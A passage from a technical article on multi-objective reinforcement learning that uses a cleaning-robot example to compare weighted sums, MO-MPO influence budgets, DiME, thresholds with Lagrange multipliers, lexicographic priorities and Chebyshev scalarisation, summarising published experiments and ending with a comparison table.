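where π_old is the current policy and ∝ means that the program scales the probabilities to sum to one. The number η_k, called the temperature, sets how strongly a difference in value changes the probabilities. A low temperature concentrates them on the best actions. The program finds the temperature that fits the budget by minimising

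η·ε_k + η·E[ln Σ π_old(a|s)·exp(Q_k(s, a)/η)]

over η, where E is the average over situations.

If someone multiplies reward k by a positive number c, every Q_k becomes c·Q_k. Replacing η with c·η leaves the exponent as it was and multiplies the whole expression by c, so the minimum now lies at c·η_k. The new distribution is the same as the old one because

exp(c·Q_k / (c·η_k)) = exp(Q_k / η_k)

The robot's options B and C differ by 40 m² in area and 0.6 kWh in energy. With budgets of 0.01, the temperatures are about 141 for area and 2.11 for energy. If the meter switches to watt-hours, the temperature for energy rises to about 2,110 and the robot's behaviour stays the same, whereas with fixed weights the same switch made the robot stay off.

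Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe this as adaptive normalisation that works for any preference, not only for equal importance. They generally choose budgets between 0.001 and 0.1, with equal budgets for equally important objectives. Learning is slow if the budgets are too small and unstable if they are too large, because the estimated values are unreliable early in training. If one objective is the task and another is a penalty, the task needs the larger budget. Otherwise the system may learn to do nothing, as the robot did at high values of λ.

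### Two tests with known answers

The researchers compared MO-MPO with a weighted-sum version of the same algorithm. Both learned separate values for each objective, but the weighted-sum version added them up and computed a single improved distribution from the sum.

Their simplest test has one decision, two objectives and three actions. Going left earns (1, 4), going right is best for the first objective, and going up is a compromise. They trained policies for three preferences, then multiplied the first reward by 20 without changing the settings:

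| Preference | Weights | Budgets | Action with original rewards, both methods | After the change, weights | After the change, budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.01 | Up | Right | Up |
| First objective | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.002 | Right | Right | Right |
| Second objective | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.002, 0.01 | Left | Right | Left |

After the change, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 have the effect of 2 and 0.9, so the weighted sum favours the objective the specifier wanted to rank lower. Dividing the first weight by 20 would restore the original choices, but the specifier has to know the factor to do that.

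The researchers also fixed the first budget at 0.01 and raised the second from 0 to 0.01. As the second budget rose, the policy shifted from always choosing right to mixing right and up, and then to always choosing up. With weights, training quickly put all the probability on one action. The researchers suspect that this makes it harder to find compromises with a weighted sum in larger problems.

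The researchers used Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem, to test how many solutions each method finds. They took the treasure values from Yang and colleagues, which make the front convex. Training with 101 evenly spaced weightings found eight of the ten solutions. MO-MPO found all ten, but with 303 runs, which covered 101 ratios between the budgets, from 0.5 to 1.5, at each of three budgets for the time objective.

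This is weak evidence against weights. All but three of the 101 weighted runs found the best policy for their weights, so the gaps came mainly from the spacing of the weights. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expect that better-chosen weights would find all ten treasures. The test supports their advice that the ratio between budgets matters more than their absolute size, because similar ratios led to similar treasures at all three budgets for time.

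### Running with a tenfold penalty

The front is not known for larger tasks, so the researchers compared the sets of policies by hypervolume. Hypervolume extends the dominated area from the Deep Sea Treasure comparisons to any number of objectives, and it is measured from a chosen reference point.

With 0 m² for 3 kWh as the cleaning robot's reference point, policy A contributes 100 × 1 = 100 to the hypervolume. B adds 80 × 1 = 80, E adds 60 × 0.25 = 15, C adds 40 × 0.35 = 14, and D adds nothing, for a total of 209. If energy were measured in watt-hours, the same five policies would have a hypervolume of 209,000. Hypervolumes are comparable only if they use the same units and the same reference point.

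In the most telling test, a simulated human body with 21 joint controls has to run at ten metres per second while using little energy. The researchers trained each method with three settings and three random starts per setting. They then made the energy penalty ten times larger and trained again with the same settings:

| Penalty | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0×10⁶ | 5.9×10⁶ |
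| Ten times larger | 2.6×10⁷ | 6.9×10⁷ |

Both figures rise in the second row because the penalty's unit changed and the researchers moved the reference point to match. Policies that behaved as before would score ten times as much, so the second row has to be divided by ten for comparison, which gives 2.6×10⁶ and 6.9×10⁶. The weighted sum lost about half its hypervolume, and its policies no longer ran well. MO-MPO's hypervolume rose slightly, probably by chance.

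The test measures what happens when the person setting the weights doesn't notice that the scale has changed. After the change, penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 had the same effect as weights of 0.09, 0.34 and 0.53 on the original scale. The last two are above 0.15, where the researchers' own broader search had stopped.

A specifier can also use separate value estimates with weights. When the researchers trained a single estimate on the merged reward, the hypervolume was only 2.2×10⁶. With separate estimates, it was 2.6×10⁷ using weights and 6.9×10⁷ using budgets. By these figures, learning separate values improved the result about twelvefold, and replacing weights with budgets improved it by a further factor of 2.7.

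### Smaller gains and a reversal

With the original penalty and 100 settings per method, MO-MPO's lead on the running task was only 11 per cent. Halfway through training the lead was much larger, 3.3×10⁶ against 1.1×10⁶, so a large part of the benefit was faster learning.

The researchers also used a simulated robot hand. In two tasks, the hand has to press a block or turn a dial without hitting it hard. In a third, it has to touch, lift and turn a peg, three aims that don't conflict. In another task, a simulated body has to imitate about 40 minutes of recorded human movement, with five rewards for different kinds of similarity to the recording.

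| Task | Settings tried (weights, budgets) | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 100, 100 | 6.4×10⁶ | 7.1×10⁶ |
| Pressing the block | 10, 15 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Turning the dial | 10, 15 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Lifting and turning the peg | 1, 1 | 2.8×10⁴ | 2.8×10⁴ |
| Imitating movement | 5, 6 | 3.86×10⁻⁶ | 3.41×10⁻⁶ |

On the block and dial tasks, MO-MPO had 50% more settings than the weighted sum. Adding policies to a set can raise its hypervolume but never lower it, so part of MO-MPO's small lead may come from the extra runs. On the peg task, where the rewards had similar scales and didn't conflict, the methods tied.

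On the imitation task, which used a variant called MO-V-MPO, the weighted sum's hypervolume was 13 per cent higher. Abdolmaleki and colleagues object that the extra hypervolume came from policies that gave joint speed far too much or far too little importance. No weighted-sum policy dominated a policy from MO-V-MPO, and every weighted-sum policy with a moderate result for joint speed was dominated. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also show videos in which the weighted-sum policies produce jerky movement, most visibly when the recorded person stands still.

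The objection is reasonable if users want a balanced imitation. But it applies equally to the tasks on which MO-MPO has the higher hypervolume, since hypervolume doesn't depend on which part of the front a user wants. The weighted sum also had an advantage here, because the researchers had set four of its five weights to reasonable values beforehand, while most of the budgets were equal.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to push a peg into a hole with little force on its wrist. MO-MPO, with budgets of 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for force, learned both objectives at once. Throughout training, it matched the better of two weighted-sum policies on each objective. They report that a weighted-sum policy at first found the hole by bumping the peg against the side of the hole, while MO-MPO's policy held the peg above the hole before inserting it. This is the only test outside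 a simulator, and they ran each of its three settings once.

### What a budget does not determine

The experiments support the claim that specifiers can set budgets without knowing the scale of the rewards, but a budget doesn't tell them what the system will do. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that a set of budgets does not correspond directly to any weighting. A householder who knows that a kilowatt-hour is worth 30 m² therefore has nowhere to enter that number.

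The choice between B and C shows how hard the outcome is to predict. If the learning step repeats until the policy stops changing, the robot ends up as follows:

| Budget for area | Budget for energy | Days on which the robot runs B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |

Doubling the budget for area moves the robot from an even mixture to almost entirely B. Then raising both budgets tenfold changes the mixture again, even though their ratio is the same. Large networks that must handle many situations may respond more smoothly, as in Deep Sea Treasure. But a specifier can't tell from the budgets what the mixture will be. Neither 50 nor 97 per cent is right for a householder whose rate is 30 and who wants B every day.

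Someone who wants a particular outcome therefore has to try several budgets and look at the resulting policies, as with weights. Budgets make this search easier because the same range, roughly 0.001 to 0.1, is sensible for any reward, but the search can still take many runs. The researchers used 100 runs to trace the front for the running task, and they list needing so many as a limitation of their work.

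### From budgets back to weights

A year later the same group moved the trade-off to a different part of the learning step. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Distillation of a Mixture of Experts (DiME). Each objective still gets its own improved distribution within a KL limit, so its unit still cancels out. But the limits no longer express importance. The specifier gives each distribution a weight α_k, and the program fits the policy by minimising

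α₁·KL(q₁‖π) + α₂·KL(q₂‖π) + … + αₘ·KL(qₘ‖π)

The paper calls these weights "more interpretable" than budgets, because they specify how much each distribution contributes to the final policy. They multiply divergences instead of rewards, so they are not exchange rates either.

DiME can also reach concave parts of a front. In a test with two costs, varying DiME's weights produced solutions along the whole front, while the weighted sum again found only the ends.

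The group repeated the tenfold-penalty test with DiME and got similar policies on both scales. With the weighted sum, a penalty weight of 0.05 worked well on the original scale, but on the tenfold scale the policies earned no reward for running.

Training one policy that takes the α's as input also reduced the number of runs. After the same 500 million steps that a single DiME policy needed, this policy covered a similar front on two tasks with a simulated human body. This answers the objection in the 2020 paper about the amount of computation, though the user still has to choose a point on the front.

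In another of their experiments, a new system learned partly from its task and partly by imitating an older policy, with α setting the share of imitation. The best fixed α they tried was 0.25 for the simulated body and 0.5 for a simulated robot arm. With the weighted sum, no fixed α they tried helped on the body's tasks, because the rewards' scales required a much finer search between 0 and 0.25. Removing the scale made a coarse search good enough, but the best α still depended on the task.

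Equal budgets are the easiest choice when the objectives mostly agree. *Learning Coordinated Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion by Imitating a Centroidal Dynamics Planner* (2021) trained walking robots with MO-V-MPO on five rewards and gave each reward a budget of 0.002.

Later research has more often combined scale invariance with limits on outcomes. In *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022) present LP3, which lets the program learn whichever trade-off keeps costs within stated limits. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) combines several objectives with safety limits in a different way and reports a better balance between reward and safety violations than LP3 achieved in tests on simulated robots. In *Scale-Invariant Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hong and colleagues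 (2024) also look for Pareto-optimal policies that meet safety limits. They achieve scale invariance through how they combine the objectives' gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the policy.

### Equal influence for unequal stakes

Scale invariance discards information that some users need. Suppose a fault makes policy C use 0.999 kWh, so it saves only one watt-hour compared with B and still cleans 40 m² less. With λ = 30, B scores 50 and C scores 10.03, so the robot runs B every day. Under MO-MPO with equal budgets, it runs C on half the days. With only two options, an objective's distribution depends on the budget and on which option is better, but not on how much better it is, so the saving of one watt-hour affects the choice as much as the loss of 40 m².

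If C used as much electricity as B, the electricity objective would not change the policy, and the robot would learn to run B every day. A saving of one watt-hour thus changes the average cleaned area from 80 to 60 m². Errors in the estimated values could have the same effect, because if the program estimates a tiny saving where there is none, it lowers the temperature until that error uses the whole budget.

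A specifier can protect the floor by giving electricity a much smaller budget. But to see the need for this, they must know how little electricity is at stake, and budgets were supposed to make knowing such ranges unnecessary. They must also notice if the amount at stake changes later, for example when somebody repairs the fault.

MO-MPO keeps differences in stakes between situations and loses only the comparison between objectives. Each objective has one temperature for all situations, and its budget limits the average change across them. If the robot's choices affect electricity use a great deal on thick carpet and hardly at all on bare floor, most of the electricity budget goes to decisions on carpet.

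That comparison is of little use if a reward's size has no meaning. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its spread within a group of answers, and Ichihara and colleagues recommend it for reward models whose scale is unclear or differs between prompts. They prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how the method ranks answers. A developer who can't say what one point of a learned helpfulness score is worth loses nothing by ignoring the unit, but a transport company whose rewards are all in euros would discard what it already knows about the relative value of its objectives.

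Unlike MO-MPO, normalising within each group also removes differences in stakes between prompts. When every attempt in a group failed in Wang's household tasks, some steps received advantages of five to nine standard deviations from the small reward for predicting observations.

A common safeguard is to add a small constant to the divisor. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) normalises each reward separately and relies on such a constant when a reward is almost the same for every answer, for example when the model always gets the format right. The constant dampens only differences that are small compared with it, so choosing it well still requires some knowledge of the reward's scale.

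Other developers reduce the influence of rewards that the model has nearly maximised. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) normalises each reward separately and then reweights it according to how close it is to saturation. In *SAW*'s tool-use experiment with ordinary GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off early and its relative variation fell almost to zero, while the format reward kept changing. Such reweighting doesn't account for how much each objective matters to the user, because a reward that still varies widely may concern something the user hardly cares about, such as whether an answer has 90 words or 110.

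## Thresholds, priorities and reference points

An influence budget doesn't specify what the robot should achieve. The householder with the allergic child can instead ask directly for at least 60 m² of clean floor, using as little electricity as possible. Someone else might put cleaning first and electricity second, or ask for a result close to ideal on both. None of these people states an exchange rate between cleaning and electricity, but most still need to know something about the robot.

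### Thresholds

To specify thresholds, one picks a single objective to optimise and sets a minimum for each of the others:

maximise V₁, subject to Vᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every other objective i

Optimisation researchers call this the ε-constraint method (this ε is a threshold, not an influence budget). If the robot has to use the least electricity that meets a minimum area, the minimum determines the policy:

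| Minimum area (m²) | Policy selected | Energy used (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 40 | C | 0.4 |
| Above 40, up to 60 | E | 0.75 |
| Above 60, up to 80 | B | 1.0 |
| Above 80, up to 100 | A | 2.0 |
| Above 100 | None | – |

For each of the five policies, there is a threshold that selects it, including E, which no weights select. Changing the energy unit to watt-hours makes no difference, since the rule compares areas only with areas and energy only with energy. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, expect thresholds to carry over from one system to another more easily than weights, because a threshold is expressed in the unit of the desired result.

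The householder bases the 60 m² threshold on the child's allergy and can state it without knowing anything about the robot. Without such a reason the threshold is a guess, and a small change in it can select a policy that uses much more electricity. Asking for 61 m² instead of 60 m² selects B, which uses a third more. Exceeding the minimum also makes no difference under this rule. If engineers found a policy that cleaned 99 m² using 0.76 kWh, the robot would still run E. No policy cleans 120 m² or more, so achievable values matter here too.

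Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid impossible thresholds by basing them on results the system has already reached. Their method, C-MORL, starts by training several policies with fixed weights. It then picks policies in thinly covered parts of the front and improves one objective at a time while keeping the others above their thresholds. Suppose training with fixed weights has produced the robot's policies A, B, C and D. A search that starts from B and minimizes electricity use while still cleaning 50 m² would find E. Trying every combination of thresholds would take far too long with many objectives, since nine objectives with ten levels for each of the eight constrained ones would give 100 million problems.

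The specifier also has to say whether a threshold applies to the average or to every run. Constrained learning methods usually apply it to the average. If the robot may choose at random, the coin toss between B and C meets the 60 m² minimum on average and uses less electricity than E, but it leaves the floor too dusty for the child on half the days. The instruction selects E only if the policy has to be deterministic or the minimum has to be met every day.

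### The exchange rate behind a threshold

A learning program usually handles a threshold by turning it into a weight that it adjusts as it goes. For the robot, the program maximises

score = −energy + μ·(area − 60)

The number μ is a Lagrange multiplier. It is measured in kilowatt-hours per square metre, so 1/μ is the exchange rate λ. As long as μ stays fixed, this is an ordinary weighted sum. After each round of training, the program updates it:

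new μ = μ + step size × (60 − area), but never less than zero

If the robot has cleaned too little, area gains weight, and if it has cleaned more than necessary, area loses weight. Suppose that μ starts at zero, the step size is 0.0001 and the robot finds the best policy in every round:

| Round | μ | λ = 1/μ | Policy | Area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | D | 0 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 167 | D | 0 |
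| 3 | 0.012 | 83 | C | 40 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 71 | C | 40 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 62.5 | B | 80 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 71 | C | 40 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 62.5 | B | 80 |

From then on the robot alternates between C and B, and λ oscillates around 66.7, the rate at which the two policies tie. The program has found the exchange rate that the specifier would otherwise have had to guess. But that rate is of little use as a fixed weight, because a program that optimises with it may return either B or C. Only alternating between them meets the threshold, with an average of 60 m² for 0.7 kWh.

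Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that if the updates never stop, the system's long-run averages meet all the thresholds and the objective comes close to its best possible value. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every threshold by some margin. Stopping the updates and keeping the latest policy may not work, because the robot would be left with C if they stopped after round 6 and with B if they stopped after round 7. They therefore train one policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and keep updating the multipliers after deployment, so the robot must keep measuring how much it cleans.

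The main example is a robot that monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region but must leave the base after one step. No fixed weights make it do this. The three shares of time add up to one, so with equal weights every policy scores the same. If one region has a higher weight, the robot never needs to visit the other. If the regions have the same weight and the base has a higher one, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If the base has a lower weight, the robot has no reason to return to it. The desired result lies in the middle of a flat stretch of the front, where weights give little control even though the front has no dent.

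If the threshold is 120 m², the robot always falls at least 20 m² short, so μ rises in every round and the robot soon settles on A. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for a multiplier that never stops growing, because it often means that no solution meets the threshold, a warning that someone who sets weights doesn't get.

The same researchers also compared how much tuning a penalty weight and an adjustable multiplier need. In one test, a neural network could use at most half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, whereas a method with an adjustable multiplier can reach the target in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. The researchers tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or less, and the other six pushed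 it to 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 hit the target. The classifier was then right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty weight that came closest to the target.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep might have found a suitable weight. The result still shows that the step size needs less care than a penalty weight, because it affects how quickly training reaches the threshold, whereas a penalty weight affects where training ends. The adjustments lengthened training by about 5 per cent in one test and less than 2 per cent in another. But a threshold met in training can still be missed later, for example in a house with thicker carpets. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend weights for soft preferences with no clear limit, which most householders without an allergic child have.

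### Are constraints only weights in disguise?

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that many methods that seem to avoid weighted sums, including C-MORL, depend on them. When constrained training uses multipliers, each step improves a weighted sum of the objectives, so the paper describes it as "linear scalarization with dynamically tuned weights".

This is true of a single step, but it is also true of almost any utility function. When a policy changes slightly, a smooth utility changes by a weighted sum of the changes in the objectives. For the product V₁·V₂, the weight on V₁ is the current value of V₂, and the weight on V₂ is the current value of V₁. By this standard, the self-driving taxi that maximises the product of its rides in two neighbourhoods also uses a weighted sum with changing weights. Yet the product selects one ride in each neighbourhood,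 which no fixed weights do. The policies a method can reach depend on how its weights change during training.

Plain multipliers can still miss an option that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, as fixed weights do. In the robot's seven rounds, λ moved back and forth across 66.7, where E comes closest to being selected, but the robot never ran E. Ramirez and colleagues found the same problem in a small example with two costs, cos x and sin x, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and the second cost has to stay below a limit. The whole trade-off curve is a dent, so every fixed penalty weight leads to one of its ends, and plain multiplier updates never settle. With enough damping, the updates settled on the correct solution at every limit tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. Damping the multiplier is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty for violating the limit, so the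 score is no longer a weighted sum.

A specifier can get E in a simpler way, by penalising only the shortfall below 60 m²:

cost = energy + m·max(0, 60 − area)

E's total is then 0.75, B's is 1.0 and C's is 0.4 + 20m, so E has the lowest total whenever m is above 0.0175. The specifier only has to choose a large enough m, not a precise value. However, the robot needs an augmented state, as it does with other non-linear utilities.

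The analysis may also misclassify C-MORL. It assumes that C-MORL uses multipliers, but Liu and colleagues describe an interior-point method for the practical version. Such methods usually add a penalty that rises steeply as a result approaches its threshold, so the weights again change at each step and there is no fixed weighted sum.

The argument is more useful for explaining how training goes wrong. If an action is good for one objective and equally bad for another, the merged learning signal is zero and the program learns nothing from that action. In the paper's tests, merging the objectives early cancelled up to 65 per cent of the signal. The paper's method, D³PO, limits the size of each objective's update separately before applying the weights. On a building-control task with nine objectives, D³PO's hypervolume was 22 per cent larger than C-MORL's after the same number of interactions.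 Constraints therefore don't guarantee a better set of policies where weights can already reach the front. The paper acknowledges that D³PO, like other linear methods, can't reach the concave parts of the front.

### Priorities

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, requires no numbers. If cleaning comes first, the robot chooses the policy that cleans the largest area and considers electricity only when two policies clean exactly the same area. It therefore chooses A over B regardless of how much electricity each uses. Electricity would decide between A and the wasteful policy, which takes detours and needs 3 kWh to clean the same 100 m².

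The specifier doesn't need to know anything about units or ranges, but the result can be extreme. The robot would use the turbo mode, which cleans 102 m² for 6 kWh, tripling its electricity use to clean 2 m² more. Few people who say that cleaning comes first would want that.

Strict priorities also behave like very unequal weights. With the turbo mode available, any λ between 0 and 0.5 leads to the same choice as the priority order. A strict order therefore can't select a policy in a dent. In a learning program the second objective may have no influence, because two estimated values for the first objective are almost never exactly equal.

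Thresholds make priorities less extreme. Van Moffaert and colleagues mention a 1998 method by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári that puts the objectives in order and sets minimum levels for some of them. In thresholded lexicographic ordering, as researchers now call this approach, anything above the minimum counts as equal to it:

counted Vᵢ = min(Vᵢ, dᵢ)

The system compares policies on the counted value of the most important objective and moves to the next objective if they tie. The last objective has no threshold. With a minimum of 60 m², policies A, B and E all count as 60, C counts as 40 and D as 0. E wins the tie because it uses the least electricity of the three.

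With a minimum of 120 m², no policy reaches the threshold, so the robot runs A, which comes closest. The constrained version has no solution in this case. The fallback is convenient, but the specifier may not notice that the request was impossible. The order becomes more informative with several thresholds. A householder could ask for 60 m² first, then for a quiet robot, then for low electricity use. If no policy is both thorough and quiet enough, the robot gives up some quiet rather than some cleaning.

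Another option is slack, a permitted loss on the most important objective. The robot finds the largest area any policy can clean, keeps all policies within the permitted loss and picks the one that uses the least electricity. With a slack of 20 m², it keeps A and B and picks B, while with 40 m² it also keeps E and picks that. Slack is a threshold measured down from the best value, so some policy always meets it and the specifier doesn't have to know the best value in advance. But the threshold changes whenever the best value does. The turbo mode raises the best value to 102 m², so a slack of 20 m² now sets the minimum at 82 m². This rules out B, and the robot switches to A even though it doesn't use the turbo mode.

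The program also has to measure slack from the best policy, not between pairs of policies. With a slack of 20 m², B beats A because it cleans only 20 m² less and saves electricity. E beats B for the same reason, and C beats E. But A beats C, because C cleans 60 m² less, which exceeds the slack. Comparing pairs therefore produces a cycle in which each of these four policies loses to another.

### Distance from an ideal point

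Chebyshev scalarisation judges a policy by its worst result relative to an ideal. The specifier supplies the ideal value of each objective, its range and a weight, and the system minimises

largest shortfall = max over i of wᵢ·(idealᵢ − Vᵢ) / rangeᵢ

Take 100 m² and 0 kWh as the robot's ideal point and set both weights to one. With the ranges of the five policies, 100 m² and 2 kWh, E has the smallest score:

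| Policy | Shortfall in area | Shortfall in energy | Larger shortfall | Larger shortfall if the energy range is 10 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last column uses the battery's capacity as the energy range. A and B now tie, and E comes third, so the choice of scale matters as much here as it does for a weighted sum.

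With the original ranges, the weights can select any of the five policies. The robot runs A if the ratio of the energy weight to the area weight is below 0.2, B up to 0.8, E up to 1.6, C up to 5 and D above that. The weights set the intended ratio between the two shortfalls, not an exchange rate, so doubling one weight halves the intended size of its shortfall relative to the other. Anyone who asks for this balance is making a claim about what the user wants. A householder who values the two full ranges equally and trades at a constant rate has a λ of 50 and would lose value equivalent to 7.5 m² if the robot ran E instead of B.

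Qiu and colleagues prove that positive Chebyshev weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy, even if policies have to be deterministic. However, when policies tie, the program can return a worse one. If the robot had another policy that cleaned 60 m² for 0.8 kWh, that policy's larger shortfall would be 0.4, the same as E's. The program could then return it, although E cleans the same area with less electricity.

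Their algorithm finds the minimum by multiplying each shortfall by a further weight, which it raises for the objective that is furthest behind. It also learns the best value of each objective, so the specifier doesn't have to supply the ideal point. For the robot, it would arrive at a random mixture that runs B on 57 per cent of days and C on the others, with both average shortfalls at 0.37. The inner weights would correspond to a λ of 66.7, the same exchange rate that the multiplier gave. The algorithm works only for stochastic policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient version for deterministic ones, where the dents are.

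### From the first experiments to smooth versions

Van Moffaert and colleagues introduced the Chebyshev formula to reinforcement learning in their 2013 comparison with weighted sums. The ideal point isn't known in advance, so their program uses the best value found so far for each objective, plus a small constant. The Chebyshev method led in Deep Sea Treasure because it found eight of the ten optimal solutions, while the weighted sum found two. In a harder test, an underpowered car has to escape from a valley, with three objectives and 470 solutions on the full front. Using 64 weightings, the Chebyshev formula found 38 good solutions and the weighted sum found 25.

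They also report that a single Chebyshev weighting passed through six different optimal treasures during training, whereas the weighted sum kept returning to the same one. They see this as an advantage because a robot could collect several policies in one run. It is a drawback for someone who sets the weights to get a particular trade-off, since the weights alone didn't determine the result. The program also compares actions by their largest expected shortfall from the current situation onwards, without counting what it has already earned. Such shortfalls don't add up step by step, which may be one reason the method did so much worse in Shah and Jeewa's later test.

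Newer algorithms have stronger guarantees, but for a weaker goal. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine the Chebyshev formula with a method that recomputes the weights on the objectives' gradients at every step. They prove that the resulting algorithm reaches a Pareto-stationary policy, meaning one that no small change can improve on all objectives at once, though a much better policy may exist further away. They chose this goal because finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard when the policy is a neural network.

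The maximum in the Chebyshev formula causes another difficulty, because the program gets no credit for improving any objective except the one furthest behind. Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation replaces the maximum with

κ·ln(exp(s₁/κ) + exp(s₂/κ) + … + exp(sₘ/κ))

where s₁ to sₘ are the weighted shortfalls and κ sets the amount of smoothing. With κ = 0.1, E scores 0.458 and the policy that needs 0.8 kWh for the same area scores 0.469, so the smooth version breaks the tie correctly. With κ = 1, B scores 1.05 and E 1.08, and the robot runs B. Heavy smoothing makes the formula behave like a weighted sum, so the specifier has one more number to choose.

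*GraphAllocBench*, a set of test problems in which a program allocates a simulated city's resources, uses the smooth version, which proved the most robust on strongly non-convex fronts in tests that also included the ordinary Chebyshev formula. The ideal point is again the best result found so far, so updating it can change the robot's selection, just as updating the estimated ranges did with weighted sums. Before the robot finds A, the larger shortfall, calculated with the ranges known at that point, is 1 for B, 0.75 for E and 0.5 for C, so the robot selects C. Once it finds A, it selects E.

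Training can still fail to find solutions that the formula is able to select. In the benchmark, the smooth Chebyshev program reached the full hypervolume on a problem with a smooth, convex front, but only 28 and 30 per cent on two non-convex problems, and the three other methods did worse. The shape of the front isn't the only possible cause, because both non-convex problems also have sparse rewards. In one of them, the program often used resources on a goal without reaching the level at which that goal starts to give a reward.

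### The specifications compared

The last column of the table applies to deterministic policies. If the user accepts randomized policies and cares only about average rewards, the Pareto front has no concave regions.

| Specification | What the specifier supplies | What the specifier must know | Can it select solutions in dents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum in original units | An exchange rate for each pair of objectives | The user's rate, the units, and that the rate is constant | No |
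| Weighted sum of normalised rewards | The importance of each objective over its range | The achievable ranges | No |
| Weighted sum, with the choice made afterwards | A choice among finished policies | Nothing before training | No |
| Non-linear utility function | A formula, and whether it applies to averages or single runs | The shape of the user's preference | Yes, with a suitable formula |
| Influence budgets (MO-MPO) or weights on improved policies (DiME) | One number per objective | No units, but how much is at stake for each objective | DiME did so in a test |
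| Thresholds | A minimum for all objectives but one | Which levels are sufficient and achievable | Yes, but not with plain multipliers |
| Strict priorities | An order | Nothing about the robot | No |
| Priorities with thresholds | An order and minimum levels | Which levels are sufficient | Yes |
| Priorities with slack | An order and a permitted loss | How much loss the user accepts, and what could move the best value | Yes |
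| Chebyshev scalarisation | An ideal point, ranges and weights | The best value and range of each objective, or estimates of them | Yes |
| Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation | The same, and the amount of smoothing | The same, and how smoothing affects the selection | Yes, if the smoothing is light |
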